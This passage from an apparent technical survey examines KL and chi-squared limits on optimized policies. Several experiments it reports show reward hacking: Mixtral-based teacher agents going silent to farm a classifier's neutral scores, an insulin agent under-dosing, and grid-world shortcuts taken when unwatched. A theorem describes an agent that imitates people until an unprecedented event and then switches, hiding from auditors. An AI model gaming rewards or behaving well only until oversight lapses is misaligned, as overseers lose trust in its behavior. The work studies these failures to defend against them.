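2. The copy is longer than the original by some number of bits, Δ, so its starting weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's.
3. Both programs make the same predictions until E happens, so no earlier data can change the ratio of their weights.
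4. Every program has such a copy. When E happens, the copies together therefore hold at least 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight.
5. From then on, the imitator gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-maximizing policy gives it.

The log of the probability ratio over the rest of the episode is therefore at most Δ × ln 2, however long the episode lasts. A policy with nearly the highest possible reward has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most 0.69Δ nats, even if the people the imitator learned from would never behave that way.

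The size of Δ depends on how much extra code the copy needs. This includes descriptions of the reward function and the event, plus a fixed amount of code for the search itself. An instruction to find whatever earns the most reward takes little code, even if the resulting plan is too intricate for any person to invent. The copy also needs a numerical threshold for when to stop the search. The exact threshold depends on the history, but a rounded value is enough. Getting within about 1 percent of the best achievable reward takes roughly seven bits for precision, plus a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the history's length.

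Even a short program may be too long for a chatbot with a budget of 10 or 20 nats, since 20 nats is only 29 bits. The earlier agent that writes 100,000 tokens has a budget of 1,000 nats, which would allow about 1,440 bits, or 180 bytes, of extra code.

The agent can also imitate people, using almost none of its budget, until something unprecedented happens, and then switch to different behavior. An auditor who checks its behavior before the switch would find nothing unusual.

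### Why more training data helps so little

The amount of training data does not appear directly in the bound. More data helps mainly because more of the simple events have already occurred, so the simplest unprecedented event takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest new thing that happened to you last month with the simplest new thing in your second month of life. They prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

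That proof treats time steps as events. "Step 10^(10^10)" is a very short description, and there is always some later step with a description nearly as short. But that later step may be unimaginably far in the future, so the result doesn't show that a simple new event will occur within an agent's working life. Better evidence comes from self-driving cars, which, as Cohen and colleagues point out, still meet unprecedented road conditions all the time even though their developers have enormous datasets.

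### Why the imitator alone is safer

The theorem doesn't imply that the imitator would behave badly by itself. If a switch to reward-seeking has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, an agent that only samples from the imitator will almost certainly never switch.

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025), which shares two authors with the theorem, defends pure imitation on related grounds. It replies to a worry raised in Krueger's 2019 post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, that a model trained to imitate human decisions might learn a planning process. In one version of the worry, "achieve this goal" is a simpler explanation of the data than "achieve this goal as a person would". Cohen and Hutter argue that an imitator must explain all its data, and that a hypothesis in which people act normally in most situations but optimally in a few special ones is needlessly complicated,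 so a good imitator gives it little weight.

This is consistent with the theorem, which also gives such hypotheses very little weight. A sampler almost never acts on them, but an optimizer searches for an action the imitator hasn't ruled out and then takes it every time.

### The silent teacher

To see whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent on top of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The agent played a teacher in a conversation, and the unmodified Mixtral model wrote the student's replies. After each reply, a small classifier scored how positive the student sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

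The base policy was Mixtral writing the teacher's lines. Each agent had a hard budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole episode and learned how much of the remainder to use on each token. The researchers trained three agents with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, but discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

The agents learned to leave the teacher's turns empty. The student's replies were then often empty too, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. Empty turns use few tokens, so an agent could collect many of these rewards in one episode. The 20-nat agents also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns.

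Mixtral rarely generates conversations that open with a silent teacher, so the agents used much of their budget on the first few empty turns. After several empty turns, Mixtral itself predicted more, so continuing used almost none of the budget. The agents with a 10-nat budget used nearly all of it in the same way but could not reliably keep the student silent.

GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the policy that had stayed closer to Mixtral.

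| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 10-nat agents | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Mixtral against the 20-nat agents | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agents against 20-nat agents | 82.3% | 85.7% |

The judge was weak by current standards, but it didn't need much skill to prefer a teacher who talks.

### How far were the agents from real teachers?

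An agent that always does what the base model does once in 22,000 episodes is 10 nats from that model. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that the agents were probably more than 10 nats from the process that produced the data, even though they stayed within 10 nats of the model trained on it.

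This inference is plausible but not conclusive. The arithmetic applies to an agent that is silent in every conversation, and the 10-nat agents had only moderate success. An agent that is silent in half its conversations could stay within 10 nats of people who are silent in only one conversation in two billion. Nobody counted silent teachers in the training data, and text from the web includes blank forms and broken transcripts, in which empty turns may be fairly common. If so, Mixtral may have imitated its data well, but web text differs from how teachers behave, which is still a problem for a designer who wants an agent to behave like a teacher.

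The researchers also doubled the episode to 512 tokens and kept the total budget the same, which halved the average budget per token. The share of empty turns stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents, although the agents might have been expected to behave more like Mixtral, with the same number of oddities spread over a longer conversation. Switching to silence uses budget only once, and in a longer conversation more of the text comes after the switch.

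The experiment did not test the theory's claim that policies with nearly the highest reward are simple because they seek reward. Silence was probably close to optimal for this reward, and it is simple, but it would be just as simple if it earned nothing. The agents also had no unprecedented event to wait for and instead created an unusual situation themselves. The experiment does support the rest of the argument, because Mixtral assigned enough probability to a simple, inhuman pattern for an optimizer to reach it on a small budget.

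### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed fix keeps the KL limit but uses an imitator designed to underestimate how likely each action is. It comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021).

This pessimistic imitator keeps a set of leading hypotheses. A hypothesis belongs to the set if its weight is at least α times the total weight of all hypotheses that are at least as likely, itself included. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the set gives it. If the hypotheses give different probabilities, these minimums add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

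The table shows the earlier example at the moment the first Icelandic complaint arrives. The numbers are invented, and α is small enough that the set includes all three hypotheses.

| Action | Usual staff behavior (weight 0.6) | Slightly different habits (weight 0.399) | Staff now maximize closures (weight 0.001) | Ordinary Bayesian imitator | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in order of arrival | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.659 | 0 |
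| Answer the easiest first | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.340 | 0 |
| Close everything unread | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Ask the staff | | | | 0 | 1 |

An agent tied to the ordinary imitator can close everything unread if its budget is at least ln(1,000), or 6.9 nats. No finite budget allows this for an agent tied to the pessimistic imitator, so it has to ask the staff. Once they answer the complaint in their usual way, their answer refutes the third hypothesis. The chance of asking then falls to 10 percent, which is the remaining disagreement between the first two hypotheses.

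If the true description of the demonstrators is in the set, the lowest probability can't be higher than the true one. For every action,

pessimistic(a) ≤ people(a).

The pessimistic imitator gives each action no more probability than people do. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, so KL(new‖people) is at most KL(new‖pessimistic). Any policy within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore within 10 nats of people. The same holds for a cap on the largest probability ratio. Cohen and colleagues describe the switch to a pessimistic imitator as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

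### The price of asking

The guarantee holds only if the initial hypotheses include the true description of the demonstrators, with some weight w. That description then stays in the set with a probability of at least 1 − α/w, which is 99 percent if α is a hundredth of w. Designers don't know w, and no program in a realistic collection will describe a person exactly. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda name both problems as the main weaknesses of their results.

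They prove that the imitator asks less and less often over time. If θ is the chance of asking at a given step, the sum of θ³ over all steps has an expected value of at most

(number of actions) × (24/w + 12)/α³.

This is finite but can be enormous. With two actions, w = 10⁻⁶ and α = 10⁻⁸, it is about 5 × 10³¹.

A toy example went much better. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, using four yes-or-no features, and clients leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator started with 531,441 hypotheses about how the agent chooses. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked her an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. Clients make requests on only three steps in eight, so it asked her on about 4 percent of the steps that required a decision. The true hypothesis was in the collection, as the theory requires.

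Alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a much harder case in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen's 2021 forum post about the method. Imagine N hypotheses, of which one is right, and N decisions. At each decision, all the hypotheses but one agree. The outlier is wrong at every decision except one, where it is right and following the others would be catastrophic. The imitator can't tell which decision that is, so it has to ask every time. The number of questions then grows in proportion to 1/w, and Christiano thought w might be astronomically small.

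Cohen replied that real hypotheses would not be so well coordinated. Ordinary data should quickly eliminate most wrong ones, and after that the important quantity is the ratio of the treacherous hypotheses' weight to the true one's. Vanessa Kosoy sketched an algorithm for which the number of questions depends mainly on this ratio. Christiano agreed that it settled the matter for demonstrators who never act at random, but he saw a significant chance that the ratio is 2¹⁰⁰ or more, and nobody in the exchange had a way to measure it.

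### Attempts at a practical version

Developers can't use the pessimistic imitator as a base policy yet, because nobody knows how to approximate it efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble, meaning several separately trained models, might stand in for the leading hypotheses. But where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse this without a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant hypothesis. Models trained on similar data may make the same mistake, and then their predictions won't differ when they should.

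Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, developed a closely related method that works on whole answers. The designers assume that some number s of the models are safe, without knowing which ones. The algorithm draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and computes each model's probability of producing it. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of them all. After R failed attempts, it declines to answer. The chance of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average chance for the safest s models. With s = 1 and a single attempt, the algorithm returns each answer with the lowest probability that any model gives it, which is the pessimistic imitator's rule.

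In one test, Kalai and colleagues used three sources of images, one of which hid a credit card number in each picture. They set s to 2 and tried 30 prompts. The algorithm never returned a picture with a hidden number. It declined to return any picture 37 percent of the time when allowed one attempt, and never declined when allowed four. The researchers deliberately made this test easy, since the source that hid numbers gave its own pictures a probability of 1 and so stood out.

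Long text is much harder, because even harmless language models may overlap very little in what they write. The pessimistic imitator has a similar problem when it works token by token. If disagreement leaves a 1 percent chance of asking at each token, it will finish a 1,000-token answer without asking about once in 23,000 attempts. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) changes consensus sampling so that it returns one of the rejected answers when every attempt fails. A chatbot then always gives an answer, but the system loses the chance to hand the question to a person.

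Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, use the imitator's open-mindedness as a safeguard. Their agent maximizes reward. Its real rewards are always between 0 and 1, but its hypotheses allow for rewards as low as −L. In a new situation, it can't rule out that the reward will drop to −L and stay there. If that has probability x, the expected reward is at most 1 − (L + 1)x. A trusted mentor takes over when the expected reward falls to −1 or below. If L is one million, this happens once x reaches two in a million.

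Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the agent causes a given simple event only after a mentor has caused it. Each extra bit in the event's description doubles the L that the proof requires, and the proven limit on how often the agent needs a mentor for safety grows in proportion to L. An event that takes 100 bits to describe would need an L above 10³⁰. The agent is still not computable, it avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, and it might build a successor that lacks the safeguard. The work is a useful theoretical alternative, but it doesn't give developers a pessimistic base policy for training a language model.

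### Does the theorem apply to neural networks?

Solomonoff induction, unlike a neural network, considers every program. Cohen and colleagues treat it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, and they argue that its failure should worry anyone building more careful learners. They also cite Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who has argued that neural networks generalize well because they approximate a preference for short programs. Ebtekar and Cohen point to several recent papers that support this view.

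Besides a preference for simplicity, the proof needs the imitator to assign probability to copies that contain a search through possible policies, with no limit on computing time. There is no evidence that a language model assigns probability to anything like that. Networks can also make the opposite error and be overconfident far from their data. The theorem's figures therefore shouldn't be used to set a KL budget for a real model. Its qualitative warning is better supported, because the silent teacher example required only a model that continues simple patterns once they have started.

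One could also object that a learned reward is a guess in new situations too, so it isn't obvious that a model of normal behavior extrapolates any worse. For some goals the model probably does extrapolate worse, because people can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if no person would have taken the steps that led to it. But the theorem doesn't depend on this comparison. An imitator whose predictions reflect its uncertainty spreads probability over many kinds of behavior, and the optimizer needs only one that scores well.

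### Are the people themselves safe to imitate?

A perfect imitator is only as safe as the people it imitates. Cohen and Hutter argue that this level of safety is enough to prevent the worst outcomes, because no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had. An AI system that took control and accepted extinction would imitate humans so poorly that any good training process would correct it.

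This argument is reasonable for situations that people have been in. But no one has ever had a real opportunity to take total control, so there are no recordings of what people do with one, and some would surely take it. An agent with abilities that no human has had would often face situations without human precedent. A pessimistic imitator would then ask its demonstrators, who would have to decide how to use a power that nobody had in mind when they were chosen as trustworthy.

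## Which distance should be constrained?

Designers who trust their base policy still have to decide how to measure the optimized policy's distance from it. They can compare the actions the two policies choose in each situation, or the situations the policies lead to. They also need a formula, such as KL or chi-squared. RLHF normally uses a KL penalty on actions, which works poorly in some settings.

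### Insulin doses and glucose levels

Laidlaw and colleagues trained an agent to give insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The true reward is a standard measure of health risk, while the proxy mainly rewards lowering the cost of insulin. An agent can raise the proxy by giving slightly smaller doses. At each step its dose is close to the base policy's, so a penalty on the difference in actions has little effect. Over time, however, the smaller doses let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range.

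A simple model with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose doses follow a bell curve, the new policy lowers the average dose by a tenth of a standard deviation, and 99 percent of any deviation in glucose carries over to the next step. The KL divergence between the old and new distributions of doses is 0.005 nats. But the shortfalls add up until the average glucose level has moved by 1.4 standard deviations. The KL divergence for glucose levels is about 1 nat, or 200 times as large.

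Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for a large family of formulas including KL and chi-squared, a penalty on the average difference in actions can't guarantee against reward hacking, however the designers scale it. Their proof uses a good state and a bad state, and the proxy overrates the bad one. If the base policy moves from the good state to the bad one with probability 0.001 per step and the new policy does so with probability 0.002, their actions in the good state differ by only about 0.0004 nats per step. But over a horizon of about 1,000 steps, the bad state's share of the time spent in the two states rises from a half to two thirds.

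This loophole comes from averaging over steps. The KL divergence between two policies over a whole episode is at least as large as the KL divergence between their state distributions at any moment, so a tight limit on the total also limits how far the states can diverge. But in long episodes, a limit on the total can be much too strict. In the insulin model, the total reaches 25 nats over 5,000 steps, although the glucose distributions are only 1 nat apart.

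For an ordinary chatbot, it makes no difference whether designers compare actions or states. If a whole answer counts as one action, the new policy does not affect which prompts it receives. If each token counts as an action, the state is the text so far, and only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. The KL divergences for actions and states are then equal when both are summed the same way. This equality does not hold for an agent that uses tools or talks with people over many turns, because its surroundings respond unpredictably and different actions can lead to the same state.

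### What a correlated proxy guarantees

Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy as a reward whose correlation with the true reward, r, is above zero under the base policy. To calculate r, they express each reward as a number of standard deviations above or below its average under that policy, then average the product of the two numbers. A learned reward qualifies if it is accurate on the base policy's behavior. For example, if its mean squared error there is at most 10 percent of the true reward's variance, r is at least 0.9.

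Their main theorem applies to any policy that avoids states and actions the base policy never visits:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared)).

- The true gain is the new policy's average true reward minus the base policy's, in standard deviations of the true reward under the base policy.
- The proxy gain is the same difference for the proxy, in the proxy's own standard deviations.
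- The chi-squared divergence compares the two policies' occupancy measures, so it covers the states they reach as well as their actions.
- The factor 1 − r² is the share of the proxy's variance that the true reward does not account for. With a perfect correlation it is zero, and the distance no longer matters.

The proof splits the proxy into r times the true reward and a remainder. Under the base policy, the remainder averages zero and has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the remainder's average by at most its standard deviation times the square root of chi-squared. The proxy gain is therefore at most r times the true gain plus that amount, and rearranging gives the theorem. The argument needs a finite standard deviation, so it doesn't cover proxies with the heaviest-tailed errors.

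### A numerical case

The complaints count from the earlier examples correlates negatively with the true reward, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. If the staff never closed everything unread and instead answered in order of arrival slightly more often, the correlation would be 0.67. On average, they would close 45.6 complaints a day (standard deviation 25.1) and earn a true reward of 43.8 (standard deviation 20.7).

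The table shows the theorem's results for four new policies. The gentle shift raises or lowers each action's probability in proportion to how far its score is from the average, which raises stock replies from 0.9 to 3.7 percent. The last two columns are in complaints per day.

| New policy | Proxy gain | Chi-squared | √((1 − r²) × chi-squared) | Guaranteed change in true reward | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
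| Gentle shift toward high scores | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.37 | +4 | +7 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 1.76 | 6.5 | 1.88 | −4 | +28 |
| Always group similar complaints | 1.77 | 24 | 3.62 | −57 | +46 |
| Always send the stock reply | 6.16 | 110 | 7.75 | −49 | −44 |

Always sending the stock reply raises the proxy a lot, but the distance term is even larger than the gain, so the company has good reason not to trust it. Always grouping similar complaints is the best policy available, but the theorem can't distinguish it from a hack, because both policies always do something the staff rarely do.

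### Ruling out hacking without promising improvement

The base policy has no proxy gain and no distance from itself, so its bound is zero. An agent that maximizes the bound therefore has a bound of at least zero, which means its true reward is at least as high as the base policy's. This rules out reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it. But there may be no policy with a bound above zero, in which case the agent has no reason to leave the base policy.

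A positive bound is hard to reach with a weak proxy. The proxy gain can't exceed the square root of chi-squared, and the bound is positive only if the gain is more than √(1 − r²) times that maximum. With r = 0.67, a policy needs 74 percent of the largest gain possible at its distance, and with r = 0.2 it needs 98 percent. For every r, Laidlaw and colleagues constructed one case in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a positive bound, and another in which maximizing the bound leads to the best possible true reward.

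Their training method, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), maximizes

proxy reward − λ × √chi-squared, where λ = σ × √(1 − r²).

Designers can measure σ, the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy, but they would need to know the true reward to measure r. If they cautiously assume that r is almost zero, λ is almost σ, and hardly any policy can beat the base policy on this objective. The guarantee is therefore only as reliable as their estimate of r.

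Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, call ORPO's worst-case guarantee weak and derive a tighter one. They imagine an adversary who may choose any true reward that has correlation r with the proxy, and they calculate the worst result for each policy:

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(chi-squared − proxy gain²).

In the complaints example, this raises the gentle shift's guarantee from 4 to 7, which is its actual gain. Always grouping complaints still has a guarantee of −45. The tighter bound therefore guarantees the full gain from a small, even shift toward a correlated proxy, but its guarantees for large improvements are almost as pessimistic as the looser bound's.

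Liu and colleagues found that their policies had better worst-case returns than ORPO's in five environments. This is partly expected, since they trained the policies for the worst case. They also report higher average reward and less variation across a wide range of correlations. Their method still needs a value for r.

### Estimating the distance with a discriminator

Nobody can write down how often a policy visits each state of a complicated simulator, so ORPO estimates the distance from samples. Each round of training has four steps:

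1. Run the new policy and the base policy for the same number of episodes.
2. Train a network, called a discriminator, to tell which policy each recorded state and action came from.
3. Convert the discriminator's output into a probability ratio. If 90 of 100 similar records came from the new policy, the ratio is 9. The average ratio under the new policy, minus one, is the chi-squared divergence.
4. Subtract a penalty proportional to the ratio from the proxy reward, and update the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

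In the glucose simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues found that the discriminator's estimates were close to the exact ratios. Ratios for rare events are harder to estimate, because a few thousand records aren't enough to tell whether the base policy does something once in a million steps or never. Chi-squared estimates can also become unstable, because a small error in the network's output becomes a large error in the ratio. The researchers therefore capped the penalty (training crashed without a cap) and left out the top and bottom 1 percent of values when they estimated chi-squared. But a proxy that overrates a state by more than the cap can still outweigh the penalty, and a hack that occurs in fewer than 1 percent of steps may hardly affect the estimated distance.

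### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the distances in the traffic and glucose simulators and three other settings:

- In a simulated pandemic, the agent sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost. The base policy imitates a mix of real government strategies and hand-written ones.
- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, but standing in a sprinkler makes all of them look watered. The base policy is one trained on the true reward, with 10 percent random actions added.
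- In an RLHF test, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters learns from a very small reward model. A much larger reward model provides the gold reward.

The base policy for glucose imitates a standard automatic controller, so not every base policy here models human behavior. The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds (higher is better), using the penalty weight that worked best for each distance.

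| Setting | No penalty | Base policy | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, states and actions | Chi-squared, states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −57.4 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −29.6 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −599 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
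| Tomatoes | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| RLHF | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | same as actions | not tested |

Training without a penalty led to reward hacking in every setting. In the glucose simulator, penalties on actions alone never improved on the base policy, while penalties on states and actions achieved most of the possible gain. The choice between KL and chi-squared mattered much less there than the choice of what to penalize. In the pandemic simulator, all the penalized policies scored close to the base policy, far below what training on the true reward achieved. The best penalized policy used KL on states alone and scored −10.24.

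In RLHF, where only the formula can differ, the main advantage of chi-squared was reliability. Models trained with it beat the base policy at every weight the researchers tried from 0.0008 to 0.08, while models trained with KL did so only at 0.025 and 0.08. An AI judge also compared the trained models' answers with the base model's. The five chi-squared runs each won between 52 and 54 percent of comparisons. The median for KL was 51.5 percent, but one run had hacked the reward and won only 12 percent.

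Designers would find it harder to get these results, because the researchers chose the weights using the true reward. In the traffic and glucose simulators, the best chi-squared weight for states and actions was 0.2σ, which the theorem would recommend only if r were about 0.98. At a quarter of that weight, the traffic agent hacked the reward again. At a weight of σ, the theorem implies that the glucose agent should stay at the base policy, but its median score was −113,300, clearly worse than the base policy's −72,600. The guarantee assumes exact optimization and an exact distance, but the training only approximated both.

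### How each formula treats a rare disaster

The formulas differ most clearly for an action that people almost never take. The 0.01-quantilizer has a largest ratio of 100, a chi-squared divergence of 99, a KL divergence of 4.6 nats and a total variation distance of 0.99. The table uses each figure as a limit and gives the highest probability of disaster that the limit allows.

| Limit | People cause it once in a million episodes | People cause it once in a billion episodes |
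|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio of 100 | 0.01% | 0.00001% |
| Chi-squared of 99 | 1.0% | 0.03% |
| KL of 4.6 nats | 38% | 25% |
| Total variation of 0.99 | 99% | 99% |

A chi-squared limit is looser on rare disasters than the ratio cap but stricter than KL. If the disaster becomes a thousand times rarer among people, the maximum probability that chi-squared allows it falls by a factor of about 32, the square root of 1,000. The maximum under total variation doesn't fall.

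A tighter limit on total variation doesn't solve the problem, because only actions that are optimal for the proxy gain probability, as Cohen and colleagues proved. If any other action gained probability, moving that gain to the top-scoring action would raise the proxy reward without increasing the total variation.

In the original complaints example, the staff close everything unread once in 1,000 times. If a policy's total variation distance from the staff is limited to 0.1, the highest-scoring policy takes 10 percentage points from the two lowest-scoring actions and gives them all to closing everything unread. It closes 95 complaints a day, about as many as the 0.1-quantilizer, but its hidden cost is 224, compared with 40 for the quantilizer. The quantilizer is much safer, yet its total variation distance from the staff is 0.85, more than eight times the limit.

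### Chi-squared in preference training

Developers can also penalize chi-squared divergence without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization trains a language model on pairs of answers that people have compared, with a KL penalty built into the training formula. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes chi-squared preference optimization, which changes that formula to also penalize chi-squared divergence.

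The guarantee compares the trained model with any other policy the developers might have wanted. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, and with a suitable penalty weight, the trained model falls short of that policy by at most

ε × √C,

where ε is the error that comes from having limited data. C is the other policy's coverage, which equals one plus its chi-squared divergence from the base policy. If ε is 0.01, the shortfall is about 0.02 for a policy with C = 4 and about 0.1 for one with C = 100. The model can therefore compete with policies whose answers are common in the data, even if the data says little about other answers. Huang and colleagues' method for selecting among sampled answers uses chi-squared for a similar reason.

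This theory assumes that the collected preferences are the ones the developers want to satisfy, and that errors come from having too few of them. More data would not help if people consistently prefer answers that sound authoritative but are wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues also point out that this work is mainly theoretical, whereas they tested chi-squared divergence in several simulators.

### When no penalty weight works

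Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested whether ORPO's objective could pick out good behavior at all. They used four grid worlds, each with a flaw that an agent can exploit:

- Box Moving has a cell that pays a spurious bonus.
- Absent Supervisor has a forbidden shortcut that costs less when nobody is watching.
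- Tomato Watering has a bucket that makes every tomato look watered.
- Rocks and Diamonds has a switch that makes harmful rocks look ten times as valuable as diamonds.

For each world, they trained a safe policy in a version of it without the flaw, a hacking policy on the flawed reward, and a good policy on the true reward. The safe policy served as the base. They then calculated whether any penalty weight would rank the good policy above the other two.

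The weight on the distance penalty has to be small enough that the good policy's extra proxy reward makes up for its distance from the base, but large enough that the hacking policy scores below the good one. Suppose the safe policy earns 10 at a distance of 0, the good policy earns 20 at a distance of 2, and the hacking policy earns 100 at a distance of 5. The good policy beats the safe one only if the weight is below (20 − 10)/2 = 5. It beats the hacking policy only if the weight is above (100 − 20)/(5 − 2), or about 27, so no weight satisfies both conditions.

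Opryshko and colleagues repeated the calculation for ten random seeds, two distances between occupancy measures and two ways of adding randomness to the policies. "Graded" policies choose an action more often the more highly the agent values it. "Mostly best" policies take the highest-valued action 95 percent of the time and choose at random the other 5 percent. The table gives the share of seeds for which a suitable weight exists.

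| Policies | Distance | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | √chi-squared | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Graded | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mostly best | √chi-squared | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Mostly best | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In nine of the 16 combinations, no seed had a suitable weight. Even where every seed has one, the same weight may not work for all seeds.

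These results don't contradict the theorem, because the safe policy still ranks first when the weight is large enough. They show that avoiding hacking can mean giving up the improvement that the designers wanted. However, the test compares only three policies, and an agent trained on the penalized objective might find a fourth that improves on the base policy without hacking. In the earlier tomato experiment, good behavior was close to the base policy because that policy was a good one with some random mistakes, whereas the base policy in this test had learned in a different version of the world.

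Opryshko and colleagues propose screening each new experience instead of penalizing distance. Their agent predicts how it would behave after learning from the experience and after ignoring it, and it rejects the experience if its current estimate of reward is higher for the behavior that follows ignoring it. This method reached about the same true reward as training on the true reward. But it needs initial data without hacks, and the researchers note that it would not stop the CoastRunners boat if the agent had already learned to value the targets.

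### When the base policy is poor

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) argues that any distance penalty works only if the base policy or the proxy is reasonably good. If the base policy is poor, a heavy penalty keeps the agent close to poor behavior, and a light one lets it exploit the proxy.

The researchers tested this in the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato settings. The base policies for traffic and glucose imitated only a few demonstrations, and the one for tomatoes had learned to water only some of the plants. The researchers gave the distance penalty an advantage by using the true reward to choose its formula and weight. In the traffic and glucose simulators, the best choice was KL on states and actions rather than chi-squared. This is further evidence that comparing states matters more than choosing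 between KL and chi-squared.

In their own method, a judge compares episodes from the base policy with episodes from the agent. From these comparisons, a network learns a correction to the proxy that mainly lowers the reward for behavior the judge dislikes. The agent then trains on the corrected proxy, and the process repeats. The method outperformed the distance penalty, and it worked about as well when the base policy was a randomly initialized network.

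Correcting the proxy reward takes many comparisons. Each round used between 361 and 6,241, depending on the setting, and the researchers simulated the judge with the true reward instead of asking people. The corrected reward is also still a proxy, and in the glucose simulator, training on it for much longer eventually made the true reward fall again.

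## Does offline reinforcement learning's caution protect against a wrong reward?

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of recordings, such as hospital records or logs of human driving, without letting the agent try anything out. Its main methods also keep the policy close to recorded behavior, but their designers usually assume that the recorded rewards are right and worry instead that the agent will misjudge actions the recordings don't contain.

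### An action nobody tried

Most offline methods learn a value function, written Q(s, a). It estimates the total reward an agent will collect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its policy, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. Training moves Q(s, a) toward

recorded reward + γ × Q(next situation, the agent's next action).

The agent picks that next action itself, so it may be one that nobody recorded. Its value is then a guess based on similar actions.

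Suppose delivery drivers at a junction always take the main road, which is worth 10. Nobody has taken the side road, which is worth 6. The network's guess for the side road is equally likely to be 0, 6 or 12, so it is right on average. The agent takes the side road only when the guess is 12. Its predicted reward therefore averages 10.67, but its actual reward averages 8.67, less than the drivers it learned from. An agent that could try the side road would earn 6 and correct the guess, but an offline agent can't collect the data it needs to do so.

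These errors can also compound. Suppose a recorded action has a reward of 1 and leads back to the same situation, with γ = 0.99, so that repeating it forever is worth 100. If the network always rates some untried action 10 percent higher, each update replaces the recorded action's estimated value, Q, with 1 + 0.99 × 1.1 × Q. Starting from zero, the estimate passes 100 after 27 updates and reaches about 57,000 after 100.

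In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) showed that this happens in practice. They recorded a million steps of an expert policy in Hopper, the simulated robot that Carey also used, and trained a standard algorithm on them. The agent soon chose actions the expert would not have taken, its value estimates diverged and it failed to learn. In another test, two agents learned from the same recordings at the same time, but only one had chosen the recorded actions. The other did much worse in every trial.

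### Ways to stay near the recordings

Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), lets the agent choose only among actions like the recorded ones. A model that imitates the recordings proposes N actions, a₁ to a_N. Another network may shift each proposal by a small amount ξ, which cannot exceed a set limit, and the agent takes the shifted action with the highest value:

argmax over i of Q(s, aᵢ + ξ(s, aᵢ)).

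Without the shifts, this method is best-of-n sampling at every step, with the learned value as the proxy, so the same compounding bound applies. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, in finite environments without randomness, an idealized version does at least as well as the policy that produced the recorded data.

Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used a penalty instead. Their framework, BRAC, trains the policy to maximize

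average Q(s, a) − α × D(new, base),

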